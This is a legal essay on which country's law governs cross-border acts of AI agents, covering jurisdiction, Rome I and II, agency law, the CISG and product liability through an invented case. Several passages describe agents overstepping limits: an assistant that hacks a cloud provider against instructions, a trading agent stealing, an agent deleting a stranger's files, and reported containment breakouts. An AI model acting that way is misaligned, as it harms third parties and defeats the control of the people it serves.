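# Which country's law governs what an AI agent does across borders

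## What the question means, and who stands behind the agent

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself on someone's instructions, for example by browsing, buying or changing files. The companies and people involved with a single agent are often in different countries, as are the people its actions affect. No treaty or statute gives one rule for whose law applies, so courts fall back on private international law, also called conflict of laws, which is each country's own rules for private disputes with a connection to another country. Some public statutes also cover certain conduct abroad by their own terms. Legislators and judges made most of these rules with people and companies in mind.

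In an invented case, a company in California builds a model, and a German company builds an assistant on that model and sells it. A user in Spain asks the assistant to buy a machine part, and it buys one from a seller in Singapore. While doing so, it deletes the files of a private person in Switzerland who has never dealt with any of the others. The servers are in Ireland. The Californian company is the developer, the German company is the deployer (whoever offers or runs the agent), and the person in Spain is the user.

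### Four questions in one

To ask whose law governs this affair is to ask four things at once:

1. Which court may hear the case? This is jurisdiction, a court's power over a given defendant.
2. Which country's law does that court use? This is the applicable law, and it may be foreign to the court.
3. Does a public statute cover the conduct? This is regulatory reach. A regulator enforces its own country's statute, whatever law the parties have named in their contract.
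4. Will another country enforce the decision?

The answers can lie in four different places. If the Swiss victim sues the German company in Germany, the court has jurisdiction because the company has its seat there. The court finds the applicable law under the Rome II Regulation, the EU's rules for harm outside contract. These generally apply the law of the country where the direct damage occurs, even if that country is outside the EU. A German judge may well decide the case by Swiss law, though the result can change with the choice of defendant. The EU AI Act may also cover the Californian developer, who has never appeared in the German court. If the victim instead sues that developer in Switzerland and wins, the developer's assets are probably in California, where a court will decide by its own rules whether to recognize the Swiss judgment.

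Claims tend to fail at the last step, when a judgment has to be enforced abroad. Svantesson, in *AI and Private International Law*, points out that states readily claim jurisdiction over online conduct but are reluctant to enforce one another's judgments.

### What ties a dispute to a country

A connecting factor is the fact that links a dispute to a country's law. For AI agents there are five obvious candidates.

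| Connecting factor | In the worked case | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's country | United States (California) | The developer has the most control over the model's basic behaviour, and a single law would cover the product worldwide. |
| Deployer's country | Germany | The deployer chooses the tools and safeguards and decides where to sell. |
| User's country | Spain | The user sets the task and benefits from it, and a consumer expects the protection of home law. |
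| Location of the servers | Ireland | A server stands in a physical place, and records of what the agent did may be there. |
| Place of effects | Switzerland for the files, Singapore for the sale | The person harmed chose none of the other countries and relies on the law of the place where the harm lands. |

Existing EU rules rely heavily on the place of damage and on habitual residence, which is where a person mainly lives or where a company has its central administration.

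The location of the servers is the weakest candidate. A deployer can pick a data centre for its price and move the work next month, and neither the seller in Singapore nor the victim in Switzerland can know where the agent runs. Nobody in the worked case lives in Ireland or suffers a loss there. Often there is no single location. Svantesson imagines an Italian company that develops an AI tool with its model and data on servers in the United States and Singapore and its staff in India and Nigeria. He writes that only a lawyer would suppose there is one answer to where the training takes place. He also asks whether it should matter if an employee works on the training for a couple of hours during a stopover in Singapore. His example concerns training, but an agent whose work runs across several data centres raises the same difficulty.

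Svantesson would rather abandon location as the test and use "market sovereignty", which gives a state a justified claim over online conduct if it can effectively shut down the market to which the conduct relates. He sees traces of the idea in the EU AI Act, in Australian tests of whether a company carries on business in the country, and in the American "minimum contacts" test of 1945. He also wants courts to be able to weigh the competing interests and decline a case. His approach works well for the sale of the assistant in Germany or Spain, but less well for the person in Switzerland, where the files were lost. If the German company sells nothing there, Switzerland has no market to close.

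### Why the law looks past the software

The five factors do not include the agent's own residence, because an agent has none. In most countries only a legal person, meaning a human being, a company or another body that the law recognises, can owe duties or pay damages. Liability must therefore pass to someone behind the agent, as an article in Solicitors Journal puts it, and it is hard to settle who that is. Lawyers call this step attribution, which means treating what the agent did as the act or responsibility of a person or company.

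The word "agent" can cause confusion here because in law an agent is a person. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) quotes the standard definition, "an authority or capacity in one person to create legal relations" between a principal and third parties. The principal may grant that authority or lead the third party to believe that it exists. If the agent discloses the principal, the contract is between the principal and the third party, and the agent is not a party to it. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that if the agent does not disclose the principal, the third party can treat the agent as though it were the principal. That rule is useless to the seller in Singapore, who would have a claim against a piece of software.

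The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), the leading summary of US common law on agency, states that a computer program is "not capable of acting as a principal or an agent" and is an instrument of the person who uses it. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) reports this as the apparent consensus but identifies two weaknesses. The Restatement limits its description of programs as instruments with the words "at present", and it cites one article in support while omitting earlier scholars who disagreed. One of them, Fischer, had argued in 1997 that a computer doing a human agent's job should be treated in law as a human agent would be. Bellia replied in 2001 that the resulting relationship would be unrecognisable as one of principal and agent. Chopra and White proposed that the case for applying agency law grows with the system's autonomy.

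Chesterman's objection, which Kolt also records, seems the most damaging. A principal is not responsible for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority, so agency law fails precisely when an AI system acts outside the user's control. In the case of the deleted files, the Spanish user could reply that nobody authorised any deletion, which would leave the assistant as the only wrongdoer.

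Scholars who do borrow from agency law mostly borrow its ideas. Kolt uses it as an "analytic lens" for problems such as loyalty and discretion, and expressly sets aside whether it applies to AI agents. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, use it to specify harms that engineers should avoid. They would address many of these harms through software, such as the interfaces that determine what an agent can do on another company's system, because incentives and penalties designed for human agents suit software poorly. Neither work identifies a second person to whom a court could apply a law.

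The Rome I Regulation (on contracts) and Rome II both cover companies and "other bodies, corporate or unincorporated", and the English text could be read to include an AI system as an unincorporated body. The German text, which lists companies, associations and legal persons, suggests a narrower meaning. It would also be unwise for a court to decide whether an AI system is a legal person by stretching two regulations written for other purposes. Legal personality is a preliminary matter in a contract or injury case, and for now national rules, rather than EU private international law, determine which country's law governs it.

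### Two governments' experts on who is responsible

Expert groups in Britain and Singapore examined attribution in 2026. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, finalised in July, deals with unintended harm. The law firm Mishcon de Reya summarises the reasoning in *AI and liability* (2026). An AI has no legal personality, so it cannot be liable. Nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI either, because vicarious liability requires another person who is liable for the wrong. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses an AI. A hospital or employer with a duty that it cannot delegate, such as the duty to treat patients safely, is likely to be liable if an AI causes harm in breach of that duty, even if the decision to use AI was not careless. Other cases depend mainly on contract and negligence.

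The statement supports arguments both for and against holding the developer liable. The more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does in that mode, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. But developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain, as Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes. Both points apply in the worked case, because the Californian developer built a general-purpose model and the assistant was acting on its own when it deleted the files. The statement is not law, though English judges have adopted earlier ones on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

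Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) convened more than 20 lawyers, academics and industry representatives between March and May. Their discussion paper, *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), also starts from the premise that agents are not legal persons. When an agent follows its instructions, existing doctrine can "look through" it to the person who gave them, but when it departs from them, there may be no human intention behind the act.

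The group tested this on a hypothetical similar to the case of the deleted files. Alice tells her assistant to book a popular class that opens at midnight, and to ask her before doing anything sensitive. The cloud service that holds her card details is down for maintenance. The assistant notes in its written reasoning that Alice is asleep and the class may fill up, then hacks the cloud provider, disrupting the service and exposing strangers' documents. The group doubted that the company selling the assistant owed those strangers a duty of care, since that might amount to a duty to the whole world. It also accepted that the harm could have happened even though everyone in the chain took reasonable care.

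The members disagreed about how far an agent's unexpected behavior should excuse anyone from liability. Negligence law generally requires only that the type of harm be foreseeable, not the precise way it happens. A company that runs a trading agent can foresee financial loss, even if it never imagined that the agent would steal from other accounts. Some members went further and argued that everybody now knows agents are unpredictable, so whoever uses one accepts the risk.

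A court also has to choose whose state of mind counts. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 Singapore case about trading software that sold cryptocurrency at roughly 250 times the market rate, the majority looked to what the programmer knew when writing the program. In the worked case, that approach might lead to California or Germany, while an approach based on instructions leads to Spain. IMDA's group left open whether *Quoine* extends to systems whose behaviour no programmer fixed in advance.

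Both documents explain who is responsible under English or Singaporean law, so they help in a cross-border dispute only once a court has chosen that law. IMDA lists the fit with foreign legal systems as future work. Yet choosing the law often requires knowing whose residence or conduct matters, and so whom the claim is against. In practice, the claimant resolves this circularity by picking a defendant and suing.

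### Which law should the agent itself follow?

Courts choose which country's law applies to a particular dispute after something has gone wrong, but someone who builds an agent has to decide beforehand which law it should follow. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys proposals to design AI systems that follow the rules a human in their position would have to follow, whether or not those rules legally bind software. For example, an agent that markets a product would make no fraudulent claims about it, but its builder would still have to decide which country's definition of fraud to use.

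Their list of options resembles the table above: where the system operates, where its servers are, where the developer, deployer or user is, and where the affected people are. They leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users have the authority to choose among these options. On the technical side, they suggest live location data, information about the user or deployer, and contracts that name a jurisdiction. The agent could look up local rules in a regularly updated legal database, and a deployer could write rules about jurisdiction into the agent's standing instructions. They also want tests of whether agents identify the right country in practice.

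In the worked case, those signals would probably point to Spanish law, because of the user's location, or German law, because of the terms of sale. They might not reveal that the files belong to someone in Switzerland until the files are gone. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the location of third parties complicates the matter. The developer's decision about which law the assistant follows also doesn't bind any court, so an assistant can fully comply with German law and still leave its deployer liable under Swiss law.

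An agent that tried to satisfy every law at once would face what Svantesson calls "hyper regulation", where the laws that apply to an activity are too complex to obey but there is still a real risk of enforcement. In 2019 he proposed an AI system that would identify all the rules relevant to an activity and reconcile them where they conflict. The kind of agent that Kolt and colleagues describe would need something similar.

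### How much of this is new

Svantesson thinks that AI adds little to private international law. He lists six old problems of the internet: finding connecting factors, claims that spill over into other countries, overlapping claims, gaps where no country's law applies, weak cooperation between states, and the role of intermediaries. In his view, all six carry over to AI unchanged. It may be harder to work out whom to sue, and courts will have to ask what it means for an AI system to target a country, that is, to direct business at it, but he calls these "new twists, but same old issues". He thinks regulators should still deal with the issues early, and that they can learn from the experience of other fields.

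The best reason to doubt him is that agents can do harm nobody asked for. By August 2026 models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of containment and hacked other companies, and *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) found no clear legal answer. In October, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House wanted to rely on lawsuits to keep AI safe, while experts warned that US law might not cover such agents. Rules that depend on targeting assume that someone made a decision, as an internet publisher decides to publish, but in the worked case nobody directed anything at Switzerland.

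A defender of Svantesson can answer that the files were lost in Switzerland whether or not anybody intended it, so a court can still use the place of damage to find an applicable law. That seems right, and it means that the new problem is mostly attribution. But it also makes the choice of law more important. If one country makes the victim bear an unforeseeable loss and another makes the seller of the assistant pay without proof of fault, the choice between them decides whether the person in Switzerland gets any compensation.

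## Contracts that an AI agent concludes abroad

In the worked case, the Spanish user's assistant buys a machine part from a seller in Singapore whose standard terms choose Singapore law. Suppose the user wants the part for a lathe at home, finds that it does not fit and has the bank reverse the payment. The seller sues in Spain, where the court has jurisdiction because the user lives there. The court determines the applicable law under the Rome I Regulation, which can lead to the law of any country, including one outside the EU.

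### The purchase under Rome I

Article 3 lets the parties choose the law that governs their contract, either expressly or in a way that the terms or circumstances clearly demonstrate. A clause in the seller's standard terms is an express choice. Without a clause, Article 4 would lead to the same law, because a sale of goods falls under the law of the seller's habitual residence unless the contract is manifestly more closely connected with another country. Neither article depends on where the assistant was running, so the difficulty of locating software does not affect which law applies.

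Article 6 protects consumers, meaning people who buy for purposes outside their trade or profession. It applies if the seller does business in the consumer's country or directs its business there, and the contract falls within that business. The Singapore clause then remains valid but cannot remove the mandatory protection of Spanish law. That protection includes a right to withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, which Singapore law does not generally grant. A user whose assistant bought the wrong part could send it back without arguing about whether anybody authorised the purchase.

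The choice-of-law clause may also be invalid. In a 2016 case about Amazon's terms, the EU's Court of Justice held that a standard choice-of-law clause is unfair if it misleads consumers into thinking that only the chosen law applies. A bare statement that Singapore law governs would probably be unfair for this reason, and Spanish law would then govern the whole contract under Article 6.

The user also has a contract for the assistant itself with the German company that deploys it. Article 6 covers this contract if the company markets the assistant in Spain, so Spanish law may protect the user against the company even if it does not protect them against the seller.

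### When the agent finds the seller

When a Spanish buyer's software seeks out a seller in Singapore, the legal question is whether the seller directs its business at Spain. The leading decision is *Pammer and Hotel Alpenhof* (2010), in which the Court of Justice interpreted the same words in the EU's rules on jurisdiction. It is not enough that consumers can open the trader's website from their own country. The trader must have shown, before the contract, that it was willing to deal with consumers there. Evidence can include an international dialling code, paid search placement abroad, or a foreign language or currency, although the preamble to Rome I discounts language and currency.

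A buyer who approaches the seller first does not lose the protection. In *Emrek* (2013), a man living in Germany bought a used car from a French dealer he had heard about from acquaintances. The dealer had a website with an international dialling code, but the buyer had not found the dealer through it. The Court held that the law requires no causal link between the trader's efforts to attract foreign customers and the purchase. An assistant that finds a seller by itself has much the same role as those acquaintances. If the Singapore seller already advertises delivery to Spain, the user keeps the protection of Article 6.

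It is harder to decide whether a seller is targeting Spain when it has only opened its catalogue to software. AI assistants can translate pages and convert prices, so such a seller could supply Spain for years from an English-language site priced in Singapore dollars. Courts relying on the signs listed in 2010 would miss most of that trade. One unsolicited order should not count as directing business at Spain, because the test concerns the seller's intentions before the contract. A steady flow of Spanish orders, or payments to rank higher in shopping assistants' results, looks much more like targeting. A seller that wants to avoid Spanish consumer law can refuse Spanish delivery addresses.

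### Consent to terms that only the agent read

The user may also deny agreeing to the clause. Under Articles 3(5) and 10(1), the court tests consent by the law that would apply if the clause were valid, which here is Singapore law. Singapore's contract law comes from the English common law, under which people are often bound by terms they never read. *Artificial acceptance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cripps, applies this to AI and concludes that whoever deployed the AI is bound by the terms it accepted if the seller gave fair notice of them. The firm considers this fair because sellers cannot tell whether a buyer is software, while users fully control what they use the software for. Neither reason is entirely convincing, because a seller that builds an ordering interface for agents knows that software is buying, and agents sometimes depart from their instructions.

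Under Article 10(2), a party may rely on the law of its habitual residence to show that it did not consent, but only if it would be unreasonable to judge the effect of its conduct by the law that otherwise applies. Kern omits this condition in *From Code to Consent*, writing that a party may "always" invoke its own law to deny that it concluded a contract. The usual example is someone who ignores an offer from abroad and learns that the sender's law treats silence as acceptance. A user who sends out a purchasing assistant has a weaker argument, having done more than stay silent. The argument is stronger if the user told the assistant to buy only from Spanish shops, though the seller could not have known about that limit.

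Even if the argument succeeds, the user may gain little. Under Spanish law, standard terms do not become part of a contract if the customer had no real opportunity to know them. The assistant had that opportunity, so the judge would still have to decide whether its access to the terms counts as the user's. Kern reports that the prevailing opinion in Germany treats AI as the user's tool and finds the intention to contract in the user's decision to use it. A Spanish court that reasoned this way would hold the user to the clause.

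In Kern's example, a seller denies that there is a contract because its own law, unlike the buyer's, does not accept orders from autonomous systems. A seller whose shop takes orders from software would struggle to show that it is unreasonable to apply the buyer's law.

Consumer law relies heavily on giving buyers information before they commit. In *AI Agents as Enablers of Personalized Law*, Busch asks what should happen when a machine reads that information. Lawmakers could relax the duties to inform, since agents can gather facts elsewhere, but consumers would then depend on the quality of their agent. He prefers to require more detailed, machine-readable information. If that information included the choice-of-law clause, an agent could warn its user or look for another seller, and it would be easier to say that the user had agreed to the clause.

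### When the buyer is a company

If the buyer is a Spanish engineering firm, Article 6 no longer applies, and the court has to start instead with the 1980 UN Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (CISG). This shared sales law applies directly when the buyer and seller have their places of business in different member countries. Spain and Singapore are both parties, according to the status table of the UN's commission on international trade law (UNCITRAL, 2026). On the prevailing view, a clause that merely chooses Singapore law does not exclude the CISG, because the convention is part of that law.

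The CISG covers offer and acceptance, both sides' duties and the remedies for breach. If the seller neither knew nor could have known what the buyer intended, the court reads an order as a reasonable person in the seller's position would. Such a person would normally take an order from the firm's assistant as an order from the firm. But the convention does not cover authority to act for someone else or the validity of the contract, including most questions of mistake. The court decides validity under the law that applies under Rome I, which here is Singapore law. If the assistant agreed to an absurd price, the Singapore decision in *Quoine*, where the court looked to the programmer's knowledge, could become relevant even though the CISG governs the rest of the sale.

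Some countries have made a reservation to the CISG so that they can still require contracts to be in writing. Kern names Russia, Argentina and Viet Nam among others, and concludes that an AI cannot make a binding declaration if either party is based in such a country. This conclusion seems too strong, because a country that requires writing may accept an electronic record as writing.

The CISG can also apply to a private buyer by accident. It excludes sales of goods bought for personal use, unless the seller neither knew nor ought to have known of that use. If the assistant orders a machine part without mentioning that it is for a lathe at home, the seller may reasonably assume that the buyer is a business. A Spanish court would then have to reconcile the CISG with EU consumer law. An assistant could prevent this by stating that it is buying for a consumer.

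### Which law decides whether an agent can bind its user

Suppose the user set a limit of €200 and the assistant spent €2,000. With a human agent, the court would ask whether the agent had authority to bind the principal. Article 1(2)(g) of Rome I excludes that question, so each country uses its own conflict rule. Spain's Civil Code applies the law of the country where the agent exercises the powers, unless the parties have expressly chosen another law. Article 16 of China's 2010 conflicts statute applies the law of the place where the agent acts, but the parties may choose a different law.

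The Hague Agency Convention of 1978, in force only in Argentina, France, the Netherlands and Portugal, by default applies the law of the country where the agent has its business establishment. If the agent has none, the law of the place where it acted applies. When an agent deals at a distance, the convention treats it as acting at its establishment or, if it has none, at its habitual residence.

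Neither approach suits software. An AI assistant has no establishment or habitual residence, so the Hague rules become circular and do not identify a country. The Chinese and Spanish rules point to three possible countries: Ireland, where the servers are; Spain, where the user gave the instruction; and Singapore, where the order arrived. These rules make sense for a human representative whom the other side can meet or telephone in a particular place. The Hague convention also defines an agent as a person, and in most countries an AI system is not legally a person.

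It is simpler to treat the order as the user's own statement, made with a tool. Consent then falls under Article 10 of Rome I, and Singapore law decides whether the overspending matters. The exclusion for agency still matters for what people did before the order. If a junior employee switched on the engineering firm's assistant, the court may need to know whether that employee could bind the firm. The tool theory may also conflict with foreign law. According to Kern, a statute in the United Arab Emirates gives technological means of trading legal capacity, while holding the business owner liable for what those means do.

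### The American approach

Courts in many American states follow section 187 of the Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws (1971). They apply the law the parties chose if it has a substantial relationship to the deal or there is another reasonable basis for choosing it. They refuse if applying it would violate a fundamental policy of a state that has a materially greater interest in the issue and whose law would otherwise govern. For many sales of goods, state commercial codes instead require a reasonable relation between the deal and the chosen law, and the law of the seller's home would meet that test. Section 187 has no equivalent of Article 6, so consumers must usually argue, case by case, that applying the chosen law would violate a fundamental policy.

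American contract law is clearer about terms that only software has read. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. Under section 14, the parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the resulting terms. A Spanish court could apply that rule only if the law of one of those states governed the contract.

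### What the UN model law settles

UNCITRAL adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and published it with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL 2025). The Model Law is a template that binds nobody until a country enacts it. Under Article 5, a court may not deny a contract validity solely because no human reviewed or intervened in what the automated system did. Article 7 attributes the system's action according to any procedure the parties agreed on or, if they agreed on none, to the person who used the system for that purpose. An unexpected outcome alone does not prevent attribution.

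The guide suggests several factors for identifying the person who used the system, including who deployed it, who controlled how it operated and who benefited. In the worked case these point mostly to the Spanish user, although the German company controls some of the settings. The model law does not cover the user's possible claim against that company.

Attribution under Article 7 also does not establish liability. The drafters considered a rule on whose state of mind counts but left the matter to judges. An optional Article 8 stops the other party from relying on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. The seller could therefore hold the user to the sale at €2,000 if that was an ordinary price and nothing revealed the user's limit. The model law does not change agency law or consumer protection,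 and it has no rule on which country's law applies. A Spanish court would apply Article 7 only if the law governing the contract included it.

It is not clear whether any country has enacted UNCITRAL's 2024 model law on automated contracting. UNCITRAL's status table of 1 September 2026 has no column for it, so the lack of recorded enactments does not prove that there are none. By contrast, UNCITRAL counts 88 states with legislation based on or influenced by its 1996 model law on electronic commerce. Countries may adopt the 2024 text indirectly, through the Commonwealth's 2025 model law on digital trade, which also covers automated contracting. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* explains that the Commonwealth law is meant to help member countries adopt the newer UN texts.

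In the meantime, Kern suggests that companies write the UN rules into their framework agreements. Rome I allows this, but the rules then apply as contract terms under whatever national law governs the agreement. This does not help a consumer whose assistant is dealing with a seller for the first time, because the two have no framework agreement yet.

The European Law Institute, an association that drafts proposals for European legislation, has proposed separate, non-binding rules for consumers who conclude contracts through a digital assistant. *Private International Law Aspects of the Digital Economy* (2024), a paper by the secretariat of the Hague Conference on Private International Law, summarises two of them. One sets out when a digital assistant's actions are attributable to its user, and the other keeps all consumer legislation applicable to the resulting contract.

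### Unfinished work at The Hague and the UN

The Hague Conference (HCCH), which drafts treaties on private international law, would be the natural place to agree on a rule, but its *Private International Law Aspects of the Digital Economy* (January 2026) instead lists open questions. These include where to locate the parties, which connecting factors to use when a contract has no choice-of-law clause, and how far mandatory consumer protection limits the parties' choice. Rome I already settles much of this for the purchase in the worked case, because the seller has a known home. It would help less if two agents traded without either side learning where the other was based.

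The paper proposed only continued monitoring, and the Conference's council agreed in March (HCCH, *Conclusions & Decisions*, 2026). The Conference's secretariat will report again in 2027, and any work beyond monitoring will need a new decision from the council. The secretariat has limited resources and gives priority to central bank digital currencies, carbon markets and digital tokens.

UNCITRAL went slightly further at its session in June and July, according to ICLRC's *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026), written by observers from a Russian legal research centre. The commission told its secretariat to work with the European Law Institute and others on model contract terms for automated contracting, which could include a choice-of-law clause. It also scheduled a joint session with the Hague Conference for November, on digital platforms, digital payments and digital assets as collateral. Participants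 discussing those subjects stressed that UNCITRAL's work should not extend to consumer transactions.

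## Harm that an AI agent causes abroad

Suppose the deleted Swiss files were on a computer in their owner's home in Switzerland, and the owner's claim is against the German deployer. The owner has no contract to sue on, so any claim is in tort, the law of harm outside contract, and a German court would apply Rome II.

### The deleted files before a German court

Under the general rule in Article 4(1), Swiss law applies because the direct damage occurred in Switzerland. It does not matter where the act that caused the damage took place or where indirect consequences follow, so Swiss law would still apply under this rule if the owner later paid a firm in Austria to recover the data.

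There are two exceptions. Under Article 4(2), if the victim and the defendant have their habitual residence in the same country, that country's law applies. Under Article 4(3), an escape clause, another country's law applies if the tort is manifestly more closely connected with that country, for instance through an existing contract between the parties. The EU's Court of Justice read this clause narrowly in *Wunner*, a January 2026 judgment on online gambling, according to DLA Piper's *CJEU clarifies applicable law for director liability*. Neither exception applies here, because the owner of the files lives in Switzerland and never dealt with the deployer.

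Swiss law then determines who answers for the assistant's acts, whether the owner must prove fault, how much compensation is due and when the claim expires. Under Article 17, the judge still takes account, as far as appropriate, of the safety rules in force where the harmful event took place, in this case Germany. A deployer that followed those rules can therefore offer this as evidence of its care.

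Now suppose that the owner lives in Germany and the computer was in a holiday flat in Switzerland. German law governs the owner's claim against the deployer, because both reside in Germany. Swiss law governs the claim against the Spanish user for giving careless instructions. A German court could hear both claims together, and would then have to judge the same deletion under two countries' laws.

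If the assistant publishes the files instead of deleting them, Rome II no longer applies, because it excludes violations of privacy and defamation. A German court then uses its national rule, which applies the law of the country where the defendant acted unless the victim chooses the law of the country where the harm occurred. The European Commission's *Application of Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2025), the first general review of Rome II, found "a critical mass of arguments" for considering an end to this exclusion.

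### When the assistant is a defective product

The owner could also argue that the assistant was defective, rather than that the company ran it carelessly. Article 5 has a separate sequence for damage caused by a product. If the two sides share a habitual residence, that country's law still comes first. Otherwise the judge tries three countries in order and stops at the first one where the product was on sale:

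1. the country where the victim habitually resides;
2. the country where the product was acquired;
3. the country where the damage occurred.

If the defendant could not reasonably foresee sales of such a product in the country whose law would otherwise apply, the law of the defendant's home country applies instead. Article 5 also has an escape clause like the one in Article 4(3).

If the German company sells the assistant in Switzerland, Swiss law applies under the first step. Otherwise, Spanish law probably applies under the second step, because the user acquired the assistant in Spain. This holds only if a purchase by someone other than the victim counts. If such a purchase does not count, no step covers a bystander, and the judge would probably apply the defendant's home law or Article 4.

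The Californian developer may well sell its model to Swiss customers even if the German company sells nothing in Switzerland. A Swiss victim might then have a claim under Swiss law against the developer and one under Spanish law against the deployer. The outcome depends largely on what counts as the same product. The European Commission reports an unresolved dispute over whether Article 5 covers only near-identical items from the same series or anything of the same type. A model that Swiss customers use through a chatbot might count only under the broader reading.

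| Claim in a German court | Owner lives in Switzerland | Owner lives in Germany, files in Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Against the deployer for careless operation | Swiss law | German law |
| Against the deployer for a defective product | Swiss law if the assistant is on sale there, otherwise probably Spanish law | German law |
| Against the developer for a defective product | Swiss law if the model is on sale there, otherwise probably German or Spanish law | German law |
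| Against the user for careless instructions | Swiss law | Swiss law |

The claims against the developer depend on a German court having jurisdiction. The EU's rules on jurisdiction mostly cover defendants based in the EU, as Treppoz (2026) also notes in *Deepfakes and Private International Law*. For a Californian company, the court applies Germany's own rules on jurisdiction, and a loss in Switzerland may not be enough to meet them.

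The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, makes the choice of law more important. It expressly treats software as a product, makes the producer liable without proof of fault, and covers the destruction of data that the victim did not use professionally. The maker of a defective component, such as a model inside an assistant, can also be liable. But the directive has no rule for choosing which country's law applies, so the owner benefits only if a member state's law applies under Rome II.

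Switzerland's product liability statute of 1993 follows the EU's older directive, and lawyers dispute whether it covers software sold without a device. Spanish law would probably apply if the German company did not sell the assistant in Switzerland, so the Swiss owner could be better off in that case, though probably no one intended this result.

A Spanish court might reach a different result on the same facts. Spain is one of several member states that apply the 1973 Hague Convention on product liability instead of Article 5. Under that convention, Swiss law applies because the owner lives in Switzerland and the injury occurred there, unless the defendant shows that it could not have foreseen that its products would be available in Switzerland.

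### Place of damage or the developer's home?

One reason to apply the law of the place where the damage occurs is foreseeability. People whose activities reach other countries can usually foresee that they might cause harm there, and victims can rely on the law of the place where they keep their property. The rule also makes businesses bear the cost of the harm they cause abroad and lets victims insure themselves under a law they know.

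An agent with access to the open internet weakens the first part of this argument, because its deployer cannot predict whose files it will touch. But the deployer can expect that the agent will cause harm somewhere, and can restrict its tools, buy insurance and raise prices, whereas the owner of the files does not know that the agent exists. A stronger objection is that a deployer cannot adjust its precautions to the law of every country its agent might reach, and may ignore the laws of all but the largest countries.

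Switzerland gives foreseeability more weight. Under Article 133 of its private international law statute, a Swiss court applies the law of the place where the harm occurred only if the defendant should have foreseen harm there. Otherwise, it applies the law of the place where the defendant acted. If the owner sued in Switzerland, the deployer could therefore argue for German law. A German court would still apply Swiss law, because Rome II applies a foreign country's liability rules but not its conflict-of-laws rules. In China, Article 44 of the 2010 conflicts statute applies the law of the place of the tort, unless the parties share a habitual residence or agree on another law afterwards.

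When the EU was drafting Rome II, industry groups lobbied for a country-of-origin rule, which would judge a company by the law of its home country wherever the harm occurred. Such a rule would appeal to AI developers because a single law would be far cheaper to follow. The objection is that developers could move to a country with lenient liability rules, and people elsewhere would bear the losses without any say in those rules.

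The lobbying failed, but the EU's e-commerce directive contains a related principle. In *eDate* (2011) the Court of Justice held that a member state may not hold an online provider from another member state to stricter requirements than those of the provider's home law, within the areas the directive covers and subject to its exceptions. The German deployer might rely on this rule if its assistant deleted files in Austria. The rule would not help with files in Switzerland, and the Californian developer could not rely on it at all.

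The deployer's country is a more reasonable compromise, because the deployer is usually easier to identify than the developer, but a deployer can relocate too. The user's country is a poor choice for tort claims, because a victim may never learn who gave the instruction, and the same fault in the same assistant would fall under different laws for customers in different countries.

### Proposals for a special rule

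In October 2020 the European Parliament proposed a regulation on liability for AI. It would have made operators of high-risk systems liable even without fault, and other operators liable only if they were at fault. Article 2 limited the regulation to harm on EU territory, so a person harmed in Switzerland could not have relied on it, even against a German company.

The proposal was cruder than the law it would have displaced. It had no exception for parties who live in the same country and no escape clause, and it would have prevented parties from agreeing to reduce their rights under it. For systems that were not high-risk, it set the basis of liability itself but left time limits and amounts of compensation to national law, although Rome II deliberately keeps all three under one law. Its recitals did not mention Rome II. The Commission's own 2022 proposal for an AI liability directive had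 no conflict-of-laws rules, and the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

In January 2025 the European Commission concluded that the time "may not yet be ripe" for AI-specific rules in Rome II. Most member states reported little practical experience of the problem, and some asked whether AI needed special treatment in a regulation that is deliberately neutral about technology. The Commission also noted that legal systems had not yet settled whether the producer or the user of an AI system should be primarily liable.

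Cappiello (2026), in *Converging substantive and choice-of-law rules in AI-related harm*, argues that the EU has harmonised its rules on safety and liability but left applicable law and jurisdiction largely unaddressed, which risks uneven enforcement. She is less willing to wait, and wants the two sets of rules aligned or, failing that, a review of the existing conflict-of-laws rules. The odd position of the Swiss owner under the new directive supports her view. Pinheiro (2026), in *Law Applicable to International AI Torts, A Note on a Forthcoming Contribution*, announces further proposals for a volume due in May 2027 and treats the subject as governed mainly by EU instruments, with national rules filling the gaps.

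A modest amendment to Article 5 might be enough. It could specify whose acquisition of a product counts when the victim is a bystander, and whether a model and an assistant built on it are products of the same type. Neither change would require a general theory of liability for AI.

### When the harm has no clear place

Harm to the files on the Swiss computer is easy to locate because the computer is in one country. Other harm is harder to place, and courts have dealt with similar problems since before the web was common.

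*Shevill* (1995) concerned a French newspaper that accused a woman in England of involvement in money laundering and sold about 230 copies of the issue there. The Court of Justice allowed a victim to sue for all the harm where the publisher was established, or in each country of distribution for the harm suffered there. Lawyers call the second option the mosaic approach. For online publication, *eDate* also allowed victims to sue for all the harm in the country where they have their centre of interests, usually their home. An AI agent that posts a false accusation on websites in 30 countries would cause the same kind of harm as these publications.

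These judgments decide only which court may hear a case. Each EU country's own rules still determine which law applies to defamation, and claimants often sue where the law suits them best. According to an HCCH summary, an expert told the European Parliament that the EU should codify the centre-of-interests test because suing country by country would be unworkable in virtual worlds.

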